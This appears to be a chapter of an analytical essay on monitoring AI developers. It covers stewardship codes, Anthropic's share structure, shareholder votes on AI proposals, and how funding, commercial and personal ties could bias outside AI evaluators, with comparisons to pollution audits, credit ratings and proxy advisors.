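If fund managers monitor too little, a government could try telling them to do more. Britain did so after the 2008 financial crisis, when an official review of the banks criticised shareholders for tolerating too much risk. In 2010 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees accounting and governance standards, issued the first national stewardship code. Investors that signed up to its seven principles had to publish a policy on monitoring companies, manage their conflicts of interest, say when they would escalate a dispute, and report on their voting. They could depart from a principle if they explained why.

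Under the code, a signatory still paid for its own monitoring and shared the gains with rivals, but it could satisfy the FRC with a well-written policy statement that cost little. Brian Cheffins, a Cambridge company lawyer, pointed out in 2010 that foreign investors, over whom the code had little influence, held a large and growing share of the British market.

In 2016 the FRC tried to raise standards by sorting the code's signatories into tiers based on the quality of their reporting. The number in the top tier rose from about 40 to more than 120 during the exercise. Yet two years later John Kingman, in his official review of the FRC, called the code well intentioned but "not effective in practice". He said the code should focus on what investors achieved rather than on their policy statements, and that if this proved impossible, the government should consider abolishing the code. Investors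 had evidently improved their reports much faster than anyone could show an improvement in their monitoring.

The FRC responded with the 2020 revision, which set out twelve principles for investors and required them to report each year on their activities and outcomes. Investors had previously been allowed to explain non-compliance, but the revision required them to "apply and explain". The FRC also began rejecting applicants, and accepted 125 of the 189 organisations that applied in the first round.

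A third version took effect on 1 January 2026, when the code had 291 signatories. The Financial Reporting Council's *Feedback statement* (2025) describes the changes as evolutionary and says they should encourage signatories to abandon "tick-box" reporting. Investors now file their policies only every four years and report each year on what they did. The FRC merged the principles on engagement, collaboration and escalation into one, because it regards the last two as tools rather than ends in themselves. It also added a principle for proxy advisors. Some respondents wanted stricter rules for these firms, but the FRC replied that it isn't their regulator.

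Existing signatories that apply in 2026 stay on the list while they adjust. Several had asked for feedback or more time because their status was commercially sensitive. This shows that they value being listed, probably because clients look for it, and that is the code's best source of leverage. But the FRC awards the status on the basis of a report, so a manager that wants to keep its clients has a stronger reason to report well than to monitor well.

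The Financial Reporting Council's *Preparing for the UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2025), which collects examples of good practice for signatories, suggests that investors' reporting on conflicts of interest still has gaps. Although the investors had been reporting on conflicts for years, many of the reports it reviewed covered only those in the investor's ordinary business. They left out conflicts that could affect stewardship, such as ties to a company whose shares the investor votes.

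Research on whether stewardship codes change how investors vote or how companies behave is weak. A study that the FRC commissioned in 2022 found that most of the signatories surveyed had enlarged their stewardship teams under the 2020 code. This is encouraging, but it relies on self-reports, and large managers were also hiring stewardship staff in countries without a strong code. Comparing signatories with other investors doesn't isolate the code's effect, because investors who already care about stewardship are more likely to sign. Comparing a country before and after it adopts a code doesn't separate the code's effect from that of other reforms. Japan, for example, introduced a stewardship code in 2014 and a governance code for companies the next year, so a change in how its companies behave could be due to either.

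Better evidence would come from comparing how investors voted before and after they had to join a code for reasons unrelated to their interest in monitoring. Until someone finds such a case, it is reasonable to believe that codes improve disclosure but to doubt that they improve monitoring much. The same doubt applies to voluntary standards for AI evaluators, such as AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, unless someone checks the evaluations themselves as well as the paperwork.

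### Shareholders who can't outvote the founders

An investor with the motivation and expertise to monitor an AI developer would still need some way to influence it. The buyers of Anthropic's shares got very little control. The company sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion in the offering and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

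Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the share structure in the company's October filing. The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each but together can never hold more than 49.9 per cent of the vote. A single Class F share carries the other 50.1 per cent on almost everything shareholders decide. It belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders, has no claim on profits, and keeps its voting power however many new shares Anthropic issues. The founders can give away nearly all their other stock without losing control. In the filing, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that their votes will usually make no difference to the result.

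The founders lose control of the Class F share's vote if most of them can't agree on how to cast it. The share then follows the split among Class A votes, so the public's votes could decide the result. The share also disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days. Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, mainly hold Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them. As a result, two of the investors best able to understand an AI developer have almost no formal say in how this one is run.

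In principle, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a delegated monitor that can replace the people in charge, which shareholders and outside evaluators cannot do. Its single Class T share lets it elect a majority of the board but gives it no share of the profits. When the company filed its S-1, four of the trust's five seats were filled, by the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if they act together with employees. He also thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI, so the trust would probably depend on someone else to tell it that a model was dangerous.

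A board's legal power can also fail when it is needed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. People still disagree about whether the board was right, but investors did intervene forcefully, to overturn a decision by the people charged with overseeing him.

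Founders also control Alphabet and Meta. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) puts their voting power at 52.9 per cent at Alphabet and 60.8 per cent at Meta, although they own less than a fifth of either company's economic value. Amazon and Microsoft give every share one vote, so their investors could win a shareholder vote if enough of them agreed.

Many investors knowingly buy shares that give them no control. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, reported by Lichtenberg, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may therefore have cost investors little so far. But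 outsiders can't infer much about their own safety from these returns, because a company can make its shareholders rich while putting other people at risk.

### How investors have voted on AI

Shareholders of American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Most of these are advisory, but a large vote in favour embarrasses the board. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Mishra, 2026) reports that investors filed 18 proposals about AI at major companies in the first half of 2026, and 13 reached the ballot. Average support was 7.8 per cent, down from 10.4 per cent a year earlier. The average for all shareholder proposals was 27.9 per cent, according to *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026), which uses another firm's data.

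The decline is steeper at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, the companies that matter most here. Glass Lewis found that average support for AI proposals at the three fell from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026. The founders' votes make these figures hard to interpret. If Alphabet's founders cast all their votes against a proposal, it can't get more than 47.1 per cent even if every other shareholder supports it. Dividing the reported result by the share of votes that the founders don't control gives a rough estimate of support among the other shareholders.

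| Proposal in 2026 | Company | Reported support | Estimated support outside the founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give every share one vote | Alphabet | 31.2% | 66% |
| Give every share one vote | Meta | 26.5% | 68% |
| Report on risks from improper use of data in AI | Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% |
| Report on risks from improper use of data in AI | Meta | 10.2% | 26% |
| Report on meeting climate commitments despite AI's energy use | Amazon | 18.4% | No founder majority |
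| Report on meeting climate commitments despite AI's energy use | Alphabet | 7.4% | 16% |
| Report on meeting climate commitments despite AI's energy use | Meta | 6.9% | 18% |
| Make the audit committee responsible for overseeing AI | Alphabet | 3.7% | 8% |

The estimates assume that the founders opposed every proposal and used all their votes. They suggest that the climate proposal was about as popular with independent shareholders at Alphabet and Meta as at Amazon, even though the overall results were very different. Independent shareholders at Alphabet and Meta favored equal votes by about two to one, but they were much less interested in AI. Only about one in twelve votes cast by Alphabet's other shareholders supported the AI oversight proposal, so founder control can't explain its failure.

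Glass Lewis, which advises many of these shareholders, thinks the result shows that investors are reluctant to override a board unless there is a clear problem and a sensible solution. It adds that some investors may think audit committees already have too much to do. Those are fair reasons to oppose that proposal. A proposal at Amazon for an AI advisory council focused on workers got 0.001 per cent support, which suggests that investors also dislike giving other groups a formal role.

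Proxy advisors probably affected some of these votes. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that support for shareholder proposals generally differed sharply with ISS's recommendations. That association alone can't show how much of the low support for AI proposals was due to the advice, since an advisor may reject badly drafted proposals that its clients would have rejected anyway.

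Proposals about how customers use AI have done better. At Microsoft's 2025 meeting, over 26 per cent of votes supported a request for a report on whether the company's checks can detect customers, such as armies, using its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. Shareholders will vote again on 8 December 2026 on the proposal, whose lead filer is an order of Catholic nuns. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), the filers hold more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, almost four times as much as last year's filers.

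In June, more than 40 investors led by Zevin Asset Management made a similar request at Alphabet, asking how the company oversees government use of its technology, including for surveillance. Nolan (2026), in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, reports that the coalition directly held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares. That is roughly 0.05 per cent of the company. Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced its support, but even the backers thought the proposal was unlikely to pass.

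In these campaigns, as in Engine No. 1's at ExxonMobil, a small shareholder does the research and larger ones decide whether to join in. Unlike Engine No. 1, the nuns and many of their allies act from conscience. Such altruism accounts for a good part of the shareholder monitoring of AI companies.

Monitoring through shareholder proposals may soon become harder. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, used to tell companies whether they objected to leaving a proposal off the ballot. They stopped for the 2026 season and made the change permanent in August, according to Ballotpedia's *SEC makes shareholder proposal no-action pause permanent* (2026). In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed that it could exclude five, and four of the rest reached the ballot. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot.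 The SEC has also begun a process to rescind the federal rule on shareholder proposals, which As You Sow (2026), a group that files many of them, condemned in September. Microsoft has agreed to preserve the right to file proposals through 2027, according to Holloway (2026) in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, but that protection depends on the company keeping its promise.

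### Would the public want what investors want?

If investors did have the votes and the will to use them, they would still monitor for the sake of returns. Even the British code now makes this clear. Its 2020 version described stewardship as "leading to sustainable benefits for the economy, the environment and society", which some readers took to be goals in their own right. The 2026 version defines stewardship as creating long-term value for clients and beneficiaries, with regard to the economy, the environment and society on which their interests depend.

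Most large investors own shares in companies across the economy, so they have a reason to care about harm that one company does to another. A fund that held both an AI developer and a bank would lose money if the developer's model helped criminals rob the bank, while an investor who owned only the developer might not mind. Some advocates of stewardship therefore hope that diversified investors will protect the economy as a whole.

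Suppose that delaying a model for a month would avoid $10 billion of expected harm, but would cost AI companies $3 billion in profit and their users $2 billion. The public should want the delay, because it avoids $10 billion of harm at a cost of $5 billion. But if only $1 billion of the harm would fall on listed companies, a fund that owned the same fraction of all of them would save its share of $1 billion and lose its share of $3 billion, so it would vote to release the model. The rest of the harm would fall on people's health, jobs or privacy and wouldn't affect the value of the portfolio. Funds can also err in the other direction. Shareholders don't receive most of what users gain from cheap and useful AI, so they might support a delay that users would hate.

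Catastrophes widen the gap between investors' losses and the public's. A portfolio can't lose more than all its value, so once it is worthless, a worse disaster doesn't affect the return, however many more people it kills. Many of the people exposed also own few or no shares. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) makes the same point about a financial crash, in which people who never bought AI stocks would still bear some of the losses.

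Investors and the public may agree more about the race between developers. A fund that owns Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft gains little when one takes customers from another, and it bears the cost of data centres at all three. SOC Investment Group (2026) has drafted a proposal for Amazon's 2027 meeting asking the company to report what it is earning from its AI spending. Amazon expects to spend around $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, and its shares fell 7 per cent when third-quarter spending exceeded forecasts. Investors who forced companies to spend less might slow the race as a side effect. They might equally push a company to release products sooner, to show a return on what it had already spent. Index managers are unlikely to do either. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that people who fear common ownership will weaken competition overestimate how much index managers try to influence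 business decisions, and the same reasoning suggests that common ownership is unlikely to slow AI.

Mishra lists data centres, privacy, misinformation and the workforce as subjects of investors' AI proposals in 2026. The list doesn't include dangerous capabilities or models that escape control, the main concerns of METR and Apollo Research. Investors would also struggle to investigate these matters. A fund that learned of an unpublished safety failure might have to stop trading the company's shares until the failure became public, so most funds have good reason not to want the access that an embedded evaluator has.

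Index managers could still help outside evaluators by adopting one policy for every AI developer they own, asking each company to give evaluators access and let them publish what they find. Writing that policy would take about as much work for ten companies as for one, and checking for a published report is almost as easy as counting the women on a board. At Amazon and Microsoft, no founder has enough votes to defeat such a request alone.

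## How do conflicts of interest change what monitors report?

Asking AI developers to publish outside evaluations helps investors and the public only if the evaluators report what they found. Evaluators need money to pay salaries, and it can come from the company they monitor, the people who read their reports, donors or the state, any of which can stop funding them.

Suppose a monitor has found something that the company would rather keep quiet. Let F be the value of everything the company could later give or withhold, such as next year's contract, and p the amount by which an honest report raises the chance of losing it. Let L be what the monitor would lose if someone caught it softening the report, and q the chance of that. A monitor that cares only about its own income softens the report if

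p × F > q × L

If a monitor's contract is worth $1 million and an honest report raises the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points, honesty costs the monitor $300,000 on average. If a dishonest report has a 2 per cent chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the monitor $5 million, dishonesty costs only $100,000 on average. Raising the chance of exposure to 10 per cent would increase that cost to $500,000, making honesty cheaper.

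Many monitors are more honest than the formula implies, and some soften a report without noticing. But the formula is a useful guide to the evidence, most of which compares monitors the company could punish with monitors it couldn't.

### Paid by the company: pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from factory audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required its dirtier plants to file an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases.

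This system had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate. Yet plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, and at most plants it would have cost more than that just to collect and test the samples, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them.

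The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced and repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's measurements.
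- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned $1,050 an audit, and the least accurate earned $700.

To check audits under the old system, the researchers also sent the engineers to some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, most of them only just. The engineers found 59 per cent over the limit. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29 per cent of readings.

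The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Differences in auditor quality can't explain the drop, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them.

About six months after the last audit, plants under the new system also polluted less than the comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Part of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty comparison plants. Capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

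The experiment doesn't show which of the four changes caused the results, because the researchers introduced them together and had too few plants to test each one separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so there was no randomised comparison. The changes probably depend on each other. Without the repeat measurements, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and still report falsely.

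The regulator in the experiment also punished offenders. When its own inspectors found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases. It did so in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when the plant was only slightly over. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from an honest audit, and they were the ones that reduced their pollution, though the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

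Gujarat put random assignment, fixed fees and repeat measurements into its rules in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. For AI, the experiment is a reason not to expect too much from any one reform. An evaluator that refuses a developer's money has adopted only part of one of the four changes, and it has no regulator behind it that can cut off the developer's electricity.

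### Paid by the company: credit ratings

Companies that sell bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate them. Investors used to pay instead. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie, in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), compared ratings from the early 1970s, when Moody's already charged the companies but Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings on average. After Standard & Poor's also began charging companies in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

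Two later studies that Duflo and colleagues cite offer similar evidence. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared a company-paid rating agency with an investor-paid one and found that their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared two teams within a single agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt packages more accurately than the team closer to the clients, and the gap between their judgements predicted which packages the agency would later downgrade.

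The few agencies that dominate the credit ratings market issued unreliable ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, even though well-known monitors have more to lose if their failures are exposed. AI evaluators also work in a small field where reputation matters a lot. The history of credit ratings suggests that reputation alone isn't enough to keep monitors reliable when the payments are large and mistakes take years to show.

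### Advising the companies you judge

Investors pay proxy advisors for voting recommendations, but one advisor, ISS, also sells companies consulting on executive pay and governance, the same subjects on which it tells investors how to vote. ISS may go easier on companies that buy its consulting, and companies may buy it in the hope of more favorable recommendations.

Tao Li tested for this in *Outsourcing Corporate Governance* (2018) by examining how ISS responded to a new competitor. Glass Lewis, which doesn't sell this kind of consulting, entered the market in the early 2000s. If ISS had already been giving investors its honest view, a rival should have made little difference to its recommendations. Li found that ISS then became less favourable to management, and concluded that the conflict was real and that competition reduced it.

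Another possible explanation is that ISS copied a stricter competitor, or learned something from its research, without having been biased before. A more direct test would compare ISS's advice on companies that buy consulting with its advice on similar companies that don't, but ISS doesn't publish a full client list. Even with that list, a better recommendation might be fair, because a company that paid to learn what ISS looks for might have improved its pay plan. Li's result is good reason to believe that the conflict affects the advice, but weaker evidence of how often or how badly.

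ISS replies that the consulting unit has separate staff and offices, and that its analysts don't know which companies are clients. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the SEC's examinations of proxy advisors had found no major violations. This kind of separation makes it harder for an analyst to favour a particular client, but it doesn't stop senior managers from adopting general voting guidelines that suit the companies most likely to buy consulting.

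Glass Lewis had a different conflict because its main owner from 2007 to 2021 was a Canadian pension fund, which held shares in many of the companies Glass Lewis covered. The firm disclosed this in its reports, so readers could at least take it into account.

### Paid by the readers: how an advisor can gain from controversy

*Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (Malenko, Malenko and Spatt, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show that an advisor would have reason to mislead even if investors provided all its income. The advisor in the model produces a detailed report, which only paying subscribers can read, and a recommendation to vote for or against, which everyone sees. It has no interest in who wins the vote and wants only to earn as much as possible from selling reports.

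Suppose 100 companies each nominate a director, and shareholders know from experience that about 90 are good and ten are bad. The advisor knows which are which. If it recommended against exactly the ten bad ones, shareholders could follow its recommendations for free and nobody would buy the report. If its recommendations contained no information, shareholders would rely on experience and elect all 100 by huge majorities. Nobody would buy the report then either, because a single shareholder's vote wouldn't affect the result.

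The advisor earns more by recommending against the ten bad nominees and ten of the good ones. A shareholder who sees only the recommendation knows that a nominee the advisor opposes is as likely to be good as bad. Some shareholders vote for these nominees and others against, so the votes are close. A fund with a large holding might decide the outcome, so it has a reason to pay for the report, which shows which nominees are bad.

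The report stays accurate because subscribers pay for accuracy. Only the public recommendation is distorted, and it is biased against whichever side shareholders expected to win, which in most company votes is management.

Malenko and colleagues argue that a crude rule can produce this result without the report obviously contradicting the recommendation. Under its guidelines, for example, ISS generally recommends voting against directors who sit on more than five public company boards. Someone who reads the report may learn that a busy director has long experience in the industry and decide to support that director, but someone who sees only "against" can't tell whether ISS had any other objection.

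Some voting patterns fit the model. Shareholders mostly follow ISS when it supports management and often split when it opposes management. Malenko and colleagues also point to evidence that the major index funds side with management more often than proxy advisors do, and suggest that funds which ignore a negative recommendation may be correcting for the advisor's bias. But those votes would look much the same if index funds were too deferential to executives, as Bebchuk and Hirst believe. Nobody has yet shown how much of ISS's advice is explained by the incentive in the model.

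The proxy advisor ISS sells advice to companies, which gives it a reason to favour management. It also sells reports to investors, which gives it a reason to oppose management too often. If both incentives are at work, their effects could roughly cancel out on average and still bias many individual recommendations. This makes the consulting conflict harder to detect, because evidence that ISS is on average no softer on management than other advisors wouldn't show that its recommendations are unbiased.

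Getting more people to read the reports would be more useful than banning voting recommendations. In the model, the recommendations still contain some information, and small shareholders who lost them might vote with management by default.

### Where AI evaluators get their money

METR avoids the most obvious financial conflict of interest by accepting no payment from AI companies, so no developer can retaliate against a critical report by withholding payment. It also turns down gifts from employees of frontier developers or made at their direction. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. The UK AI Security Institute is among its supporters.

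Developers give METR free *tokens*, the units of text that they bill other customers for. METR describes the amount as significant but gives no figure. Gyges puts the value in the millions of dollars and says that an organisation that accepts them isn't independent. But METR uses free tokens both to test developers' new models and for its general research and engineering, and Gyges doesn't distinguish between the two. METR has to run a model to test it, and it would be strange if donors had to pay the developer for that. Free tokens for general research and engineering are closer to a subsidy. METR could buy those with donors' money, or publish what they would have cost so that readers could judge.

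A policy on money can't remove METR's dependence on access, because an evaluator that specialises in unreleased models and internal records would have little to do if developers stopped inviting it. So F in the formula isn't zero, though it is smaller than it would be with a contract at stake.

Transluce and its staff take no payment for their pilot at OpenAI, but OpenAI pays for the computing and provides equipment and a place to work. OpenAI also approves the staff that Transluce sends and may screen them for conflicts of interest, so the company being examined can vet its examiners' independence. The fuller assessment due in early 2027 creates a larger conflict of interest, because Transluce will be writing its first report while still negotiating access for its second.

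State funding would remove some of these pressures and add others. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because the state's own inspections seemed to be failing. In AI, a government may want its country's companies to succeed, or may dislike the views of the people who test them.

### A few donors, some with shares in Anthropic

Donors can have conflicts too. METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Gyges traces another link between METR and Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, the largest source of charitable money for AI safety. Its main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there and is married to Anthropic's president. Under its old name, Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR split off. It had also funded a programme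 at the research institute RAND that provided $10 million of METR's recent funding.

Gyges suspects that the RAND money was meant for METR all along. He admits that he can't prove this, though the links are on record.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, finds similar links across the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. In his account, wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how the public would react if oil companies and their investors had the same ties to a group that monitored pollution. Readers who dismissed harsh reports as the work of enemies and mild ones as the work of friends would learn nothing from either.

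The comparison with oil is weaker than it looks. A donor's shares would distort a report on Anthropic only if the donor wanted a favourable report and the evaluator knew this and acted on it. Many of these donors give money because they fear what the developers are building. They belong to or sympathise with *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often treats preventing AI catastrophe as a top priority. Their beliefs may push an evaluator towards a critical report, even though their shares give them a reason to want a favourable one.

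That creates a problem like the one in the controversy model. An organisation funded by donors who worry about AI may find its next grant harder to justify after a convincing finding that AI is safe. It therefore has a reason to describe the danger as unsettled, even if every detail in its reports is correct. No study has tested whether evaluators do this. The possibility is also relevant to anyone concerned that Anthropic's investors influence METR, though it would make reports too pessimistic rather than too favourable.

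Relying on a few donors makes either problem worse, because losing one donor could close a programme. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) consider philanthropic support too unpredictable to sustain the field and propose that developers pay into a common fund that chooses the assessors.

### Evaluators with something to sell

Accenture and Goodfire have ordinary commercial interests as well. In December 2025 Accenture, now one of Anthropic's evaluators, announced a partnership under which it would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Anthropic's Claude models and help its clients adopt them. If an evaluation made Claude look dangerous, Accenture would find it harder to sell the services it has built around Claude. Anthropic says an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. Accenture is so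 large that it could meet that test and still have a lot of business at stake.

Arthur Andersen's size gave little protection against conflicts of interest when it audited Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after a huge accounting fraud. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. The total was less than 1 per cent of Andersen's revenue, so the firm did not depend on Enron financially, but the partner in charge of the audit had built his career on Enron.

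It therefore matters whether the people who write Accenture's evaluations, or their managers, are also rewarded for selling Claude. Neither Accenture nor Anthropic has published enough to tell.

Goodfire has ties to two competing AI developers. Its pilot at OpenAI gives it a reason to please OpenAI, but Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026) raises this case in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* and notes that it isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over the firm. He contrasts AI practice with that of American heart associations, which treat a tie to a maker of a competing product as relevant when they write medical guidelines. An expert with such a tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

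An investor who owned part of Anthropic might like Goodfire to find serious faults at OpenAI. OpenAI presumably knows about the investment and chose Goodfire anyway. Most of the findings will go to OpenAI's researchers rather than the public. The investment would matter more if Goodfire were publishing a comparison of the two companies' models.

### Job offers, former employers and marriages

Most people who know how frontier models work have worked at the companies that build them or live among people who do. As Gyges notes, METR's frontier risk report disclosed that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR shares a research centre with some of them.

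In September 2026 these ties became a political issue. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the established evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR had also just hired someone from Anthropic.

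METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had finished. That timing is a good answer to the charge that he was overseeing OpenAI while his wife investigated it, but it doesn't cover later work, such as the new assessment inside OpenAI that METR agreed to in November. The simplest way to deal with the conflict of interest would be for his wife to take no part in that assessment.

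Curi reports that AI companies and safety officials also defended hiring people who used to work for developers, arguing that the field has always been small and that these people are well suited to the work. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that judging developers' increasingly complex safety arguments means employing people who might otherwise work for them. She is right that an outsider with no ties to developers might not know what to look for. A rule excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would reduce errors caused by conflicts of interest but add errors caused by a lack of expertise.

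Some ties to a developer are more worrying than others. Someone who has left the company and sold their shares has nothing more to gain from it, and may be harder to fool. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often can't sell their shares for some time, so they still have a direct interest in the company's value. The prospect of a job is worse still, because the company can wait to see an evaluator's results before deciding whether to offer one.

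Bak-Coleman identified a conflict of interest in METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic between August and October 2026, which METR published two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks itself, but the standard AEF-1 checklist it filled in covers only whether an evaluator works for the developer at the time of the evaluation, and none did.

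Two other cases he found involve past work for OpenAI. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's risk report on four developers, including OpenAI. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and is named as a contributor to its report on the model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. Neither case is improper in itself. Scientific journals routinely ask authors to declare such ties, and PNAS asks about the previous four years.

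METR's own policy is stricter than the checklist. It requires staff to ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". By that test, disclosing the job talks was not enough. Many reasonable people would trust a report less if someone who worked on it might soon be employed by the company it described, and METR could have taken that person off the project. The risk to accuracy may have been small, since several people worked on the assessment and could check one another. But METR's influence depends on being believed, and a developer that dislikes a future report could use the conflict as a reason to dismiss it.

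### Has any of these ties changed a finding?

No one has shown that a financial, commercial or personal tie changed what an AI evaluator reported. The free tokens, the pilot's terms, Anthropic's stake in Goodfire, the job talks and the staff moves are all on record, but critics infer bias from them without identifying a result that an evaluator altered or left out because of them.

METR has also published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and that a staff survey it relied on was poor evidence about the overall risk. Six months later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the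 company's early warning threshold. The review appeared on the same day as the assessment involving the job talks.

These reports are good evidence that METR isn't a rubber stamp, but they can't show that it is unbiased. Even under Gujarat's old system, auditors reported about one reading in six as over the limit while falsifying many of the others. A biased monitor may criticise a company's reasoning freely and become cautious only when a finding would delay a product or disrupt a share sale.

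The researchers in Gujarat could measure the bias because they sent someone else to take the same readings. Nobody has done this for an evaluation inside an AI developer, where outsiders usually can't see the evidence. METR's November assessment relies largely on material that Anthropic redacted from the published version, so readers can't check whether the job talks influenced it. In the formula, q is close to zero for the most important work that AI evaluators do, and the honesty of their reports depends mainly on their own conscience.

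## What goes wrong when everyone follows the same few monitors?

An honest monitor can still make mistakes, and its mistakes do more damage when everyone relies on it. If eleven investors each study a company, ten can outvote one who misreads the accounts, but if all eleven follow an advisor that misreads them, they will all vote based on the same mistake.

In *Proxy Advisory Firms*, Malenko and Malenko (2019) used a mathematical model to work out when this kind of reliance leaves shareholders worse off. Both economists also worked on the model of how an advisor can profit from controversy, but the advisor in this model has no reason to mislead anyone and its recommendations are unbiased.

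### How a good advisor can make a group worse

In the model, N shareholders own one share each and vote on a proposal that is equally likely to be good or bad. Approving a good proposal adds 1 to the value of every share, approving a bad one subtracts 1, and rejecting either changes nothing. The vote has four steps:

1. A single advisor sets a fee, f, for a recommendation that is right with probability π.
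2. Each shareholder decides whether to buy the recommendation or do their own research, which costs c and gives the right answer with probability p. They can also do neither.
3. Shareholders vote according to what they learned, and those who learned nothing guess.
4. The majority decides.

When shareholders buy the same recommendation instead of doing their own research, their mistakes are no longer independent, so they are all right or all wrong together.

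One vote changes the result only if the others split evenly. Let T be the probability of such a tie, and suppose that all the other shareholders are either following the advisor or guessing. The last shareholder then does better to buy the recommendation than to do research if

T × (π − ½) − f > T × (p − ½) − c

If the two cost the same, the shareholder picks the more accurate one, even if the difference is tiny. A tie gives no reason to doubt the advisor, because the votes on the other side are only guesses. So the shareholder makes the same choice no matter how many others already follow the advisor.

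A group can do worse when everyone follows the same advisor than when its members judge independently. If eleven voters each reach the right answer 65 per cent of the time and work independently, the majority is right about 85 per cent of the time, because the group fails only when at least six of them are wrong at once. If all eleven follow an advisor who is right 80 per cent of the time, the group is right only 80 per cent of the time, even though the advisor is more accurate than any one voter.

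The group does best when a few voters follow the advisor and the rest don't:

| Voters who follow the advisor | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85.1% |
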